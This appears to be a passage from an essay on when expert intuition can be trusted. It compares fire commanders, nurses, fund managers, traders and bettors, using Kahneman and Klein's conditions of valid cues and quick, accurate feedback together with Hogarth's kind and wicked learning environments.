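A weakness of the lists is that researchers did not judge all professions by the same standard. Researchers in Klein's tradition usually identify experts by asking their colleagues, while those in Kahneman's compare experts with the best available statistical model. A psychologist could be better than any novice and still do worse than the model. Fire commanders might also look less impressive if somebody built a good model of burning buildings and compared them with it.

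Kahneman and Klein infer that long-term political forecasting is impossible, partly from Philip Tetlock's finding that the experts he studied did no better than newspaper readers. This inference risks being circular, because experts can also fail by using good cues badly. The best forecasters in Tetlock's later research were well calibrated, although they mostly predicted events in the near future.

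To avoid this problem, researchers have to measure how predictable a task is separately from how well people do it. *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997) did this for forecasts of temperature and of rain or snow. A task's predictability was an excellent guide to forecast accuracy, which differed much more between tasks than between forecasters. The forecasters did about as well as a statistical model, so they were presumably using most of the information in the cues. This supports Kahneman and Klein's account better than the lists of professions do, though it covers only one profession.

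### When experience teaches the wrong lesson

In the early twentieth century, a doctor at a New York hospital became known for predicting typhoid before patients had clear symptoms. His predictions were invariably right because he examined patients' tongues with his fingers without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease.

The psychologist Robin Hogarth uses this story to illustrate what he calls a wicked learning environment, in which feedback is missing or misleading. In a kind environment, feedback is plentiful and accurate. The doctor practiced often and saw the results fairly soon, but this experience made him more confident in a skill he did not have.

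*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) distinguishes kind from wicked environments more exactly, by comparing the situation in which someone learns with the one in which they use what they have learned. An environment is kind if the two differ only by chance, even if outcomes are hard to predict, and wicked if they differ systematically. More experience gradually overcomes chance differences but may do nothing about systematic ones.

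Suppose a manager hires only applicants who score above 10 on a test, and gives them all excellent mentors. The manager never sees how the rejected applicants would have done, and those hired may do well because of the mentors. After hiring 500 people, the manager could be completely sure that the test works even if it is worthless.

Investors face similar problems. Fund companies close funds that perform badly, so the ones still on sale make past returns look too good. If five funds returned 8 per cent a year and five returned 2 per cent, the average was 5 per cent, but a saver who sees only the first five will think it was 8. Hogarth and colleagues also describe the "hot stove" effect, in which people avoid anything that once turned out badly and so never find out whether they were unlucky. A saver who sells after a crash and never buys shares again is like Meacham and Bergstrom's fox,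 which gave up digging after meeting too many badgers.

A walker in the forest who runs from every noise learns little. Hogarth (2002), in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition*, describes someone who hears a loud noise and moves away before realising what it is. He thinks some automatic responses are more inborn than others, but that many, if not most, are learned. Jumping at loud noises could well be inborn, but telling a deer from a bear by its footsteps must take practice. The learning account is therefore compatible with an evolved fear of noises. It mainly conflicts with the idea that people misjudge shares because they inherited the wrong instincts.

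### Does the price already contain the answer?

Kahneman and Klein trust a fire commander's intuition about a building more than a trader's intuition about a share. A building that is about to collapse probably gives early signs. They think it unlikely that any public information can predict how well a particular share will do, because the price would already reflect that information.

Suppose a share costs $100, and everybody can see that a new product will make it worth $110 next month. Buyers will compete for the share until it costs almost $110 today. The product is still a good sign for the company, but a new buyer can no longer use it to predict that the share will rise. Signs of danger in a burning building stay useful however many firefighters notice them.

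Larrick and Feiler conclude that valuing a company is a learnable skill but that beating the market is not. If a company earns $5 a share and investors generally pay 20 times earnings, a sensible value for the share is $100. Other analysts can do the same calculation, so it gives nobody an advantage. Larrick and Feiler compare this with American football teams choosing college players. Any team's scouts can judge players better than a novice, but they are all so good at it that no team consistently chooses better than the others.

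They also report that experienced bettors on horse races can estimate probabilities almost perfectly, but this need not make them any money. If everybody knows that a horse has a 20 per cent chance of winning, a $1 bet might return $5 if the horse wins, which would only break even on average. The track then takes its share, so the bettor loses money on average despite being right about the odds.

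The argument about prices has limits. Somebody has to do the research that gets information into the price, and few people would do it if they never earned anything from it. Competition also removes the advantage of skill only when rivals are about equally good. Kahneman and Klein count poker as an environment with valid cues because better players win more often over many hands, even though every player is trying to outwit the others. Buffett did not need better cues than his rivals to profit from earthquake insurance in California, because hardly anyone else would sell it.

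### What the fund managers' purchases show

The study of professional fund managers tests this more directly. Akepanidtaworn and colleagues found that the managers' purchases did 116 basis points better over a year than random ones. If public information were useless for choosing shares, the purchases should have done no better. The result counts against Kahneman and Klein's description of share-picking as a "zero-validity environment", though Kahneman and Klein add that the description is only approximately true.

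The managers may have been unusually good. On average they beat their indexes comfortably. According to Morningstar's *Professional stock investors have two jobs*, the typical manager of a US share fund is slightly ahead of the index before expenses and slightly behind afterwards. These managers also researched a lot before buying, so their success is little evidence for gut feeling.

An advantage of 116 basis points would be very hard to learn from experience. Suppose the gap between a purchase and its random alternative varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The purchase then does better only about 51.5 per cent of the time. To be reasonably sure that the advantage was real, a manager would need the results of about

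(2 × 30 / 1.16)² ≈ 2,700

independent purchases. A manager who owns 78 companies and keeps each for at least a year makes no more than 78 new choices a year, so this would take over 34 years.

A nurse could learn a good cue much sooner. If 60 per cent of babies with a certain skin tone had an infection, compared with 10 per cent of the others, she would see about 12 infections among the first 20 babies with that skin tone and about two among the first 20 without it. Fund managers may still learn to judge businesses, since they can see whether a company's profits grow as they expected. But Kahneman and Klein doubt that this skill extends to judging whether a company's shares are too cheap.

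### Weak cues and simple formulas

When cues are weak, a formula usually makes better use of them than a person does. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared experts' judgements with mechanical predictions. The mechanical predictions were better in 63 studies, about as good in 65, and worse in only eight.

They attribute much of this advantage to consistency, since people often judge the same case differently on different days. In a study by Lewis Goldberg, 29 clinicians used personality tests to diagnose patients. Goldberg then built a statistical model of how each clinician weighed the test scores. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they copied, even though everything in them came from the clinicians' own judgements.

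This may partly explain why the 1/N rule does so well, since it gives the same answer every day regardless of the investor's mood. It also suggests that firms trading by computer should be better than private traders at exploiting any weak patterns in prices.

Intuition can still help people notice when a calculation has gone badly wrong. Hogarth imagines a shopper who expects to pay about $100 for groceries and hears that the bill is $2,376.53. The shopper can't add up the prices mentally, but knows roughly what a full trolley costs and suspects a misplaced decimal point. Hogarth cites the psychologist Kenneth Hammond, who argued that intuition is rarely exactly right but seldom far wrong, whereas analysis can produce very large errors. An investor has the same reason to suspect a formula that recommends putting 635 per cent of the money in one fund.

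### Feeling sure

People can't tell a skilled intuition from an unskilled one by how confident they feel. In the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt he could foresee how each would do. Results from the training school showed his assessments were practically worthless, but he still felt just as sure about the next candidate.

Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often depends on whether the evidence is consistent, not on how good it is. Someone who reads five articles praising a company may feel five times as sure of its shares, even if all five repeat the same press release. So the London traders' feeling that a trade is right is not enough to show that the trade is good. Kahneman and Klein recommend looking instead at the environment and at what the person has had the chance to learn from it.

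### Comparing the cases

The table compares the main cases on these tests and on the two others that matter most for risk and caution: whether the odds are known, and how much worse one of the two possible mistakes would be than the other.

| Case | Are the odds known? | How unequal are the costs of the two errors? | Are the cues valid? | Is feedback quick and honest? | Do rivals act on the same cues? | How does intuition fare? |
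|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting on the coin | Yes | Very, for large mistakes: overbetting can ruin a player, underbetting slows growth | Yes, the stated odds | Yes, but noisy | No | Badly |
| Ellsberg's urns | For one urn only | Equal | No cues to the unknown mix | Usually none | No | Most people avoid the unknown urn, often at little cost |
| Noise in the forest | No | Very | Probably, but unmeasured | Not for a walker who runs | No | Often wrong, but safe |
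| Dividing money among funds | No | Fairly equal | Weak | Slow | Yes | Untested, but a rule that ignores hunches does well |
| Frequent private trading | No | Fairly equal | Very weak | Quick for day traders, but noisy | Yes, often with better data | Probably badly |
| Fund managers' purchases | No | Fairly equal | Weak | Slow, but visible | Yes | Well, with research |
| Fund managers' sales | No | Fairly equal | Weak | Slow and mostly hidden | Yes | Badly |
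| London futures traders | No | Fairly equal | Unclear | Quick | Yes | Perhaps well |
| Fire commanders and nurses | No | Very | Yes | Fairly | No | Well |

Whether the odds are known does little to predict how well intuition works. The coin players knew the odds exactly, and many still went bust, while the volunteers in Copenhagen, who chose within seconds between 50–50 gambles, did well. Neither fire commanders nor frequent traders can be given exact odds, yet the commanders do well and the traders lose money.

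People with poor judgment can still stay safe when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. A walker who can't tell a lion from the wind can run from every noise, as long as running takes little time and effort. An investor who has to guess whether each of 100 shares will beat the average has no such safe option. If half of them will, an investor with no skill can expect to get 50 wrong, whether by always guessing yes, always guessing no or tossing a coin. Missing a $100 gain leaves the investor as far behind as losing $100, unless the investor can't afford the loss.

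But when one mistake is more harmful than the other, only people who lean towards the less harmful one are protected. The walker who runs from the wind leans this way, as did coin players who bet a little too cautiously on heads and gave up only some growth. Many other players risked ruin by staking far too much.

People need both valid cues and accurate feedback to become good judges. The day traders in Brazil and Taiwan got quick results but may have had almost nothing to learn from them. The fund managers' purchases suggest that they had useful cues, but they got little feedback on their sales.

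### The weakest comparisons

The forest result comes mostly from models. Biologists have shown that how readily animals flee depends on danger and hunger, but nobody has measured how reliably a noise indicates a predator to a person walking in a forest, or how often people run when they hear one.

It is also unclear how much intuition contributed to the bad results of the coin players and frequent traders, since many of them may have followed deliberate rules. The London study had 18 traders and relied on a doubtful heartbeat-counting test, so it is too weak to show that quick feedback can produce good intuition in a market.

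The investment cases share several features that could explain why their cues are weak. Investors compete with one another, companies change, outcomes are noisy, and most investors wait a long time for results. Firefighting differs from investing in nearly all these ways, so comparing the two can't show which difference matters most. An experiment could separate them by letting people trade in an artificial market with a hidden but reliable cue. If people learned to use the cue when trading alone, then lost their advantage as others who could see it joined the market, competition would be the likely cause. If they never learned to use it even when alone, the problem would lie in the feedback or in the way people learn.
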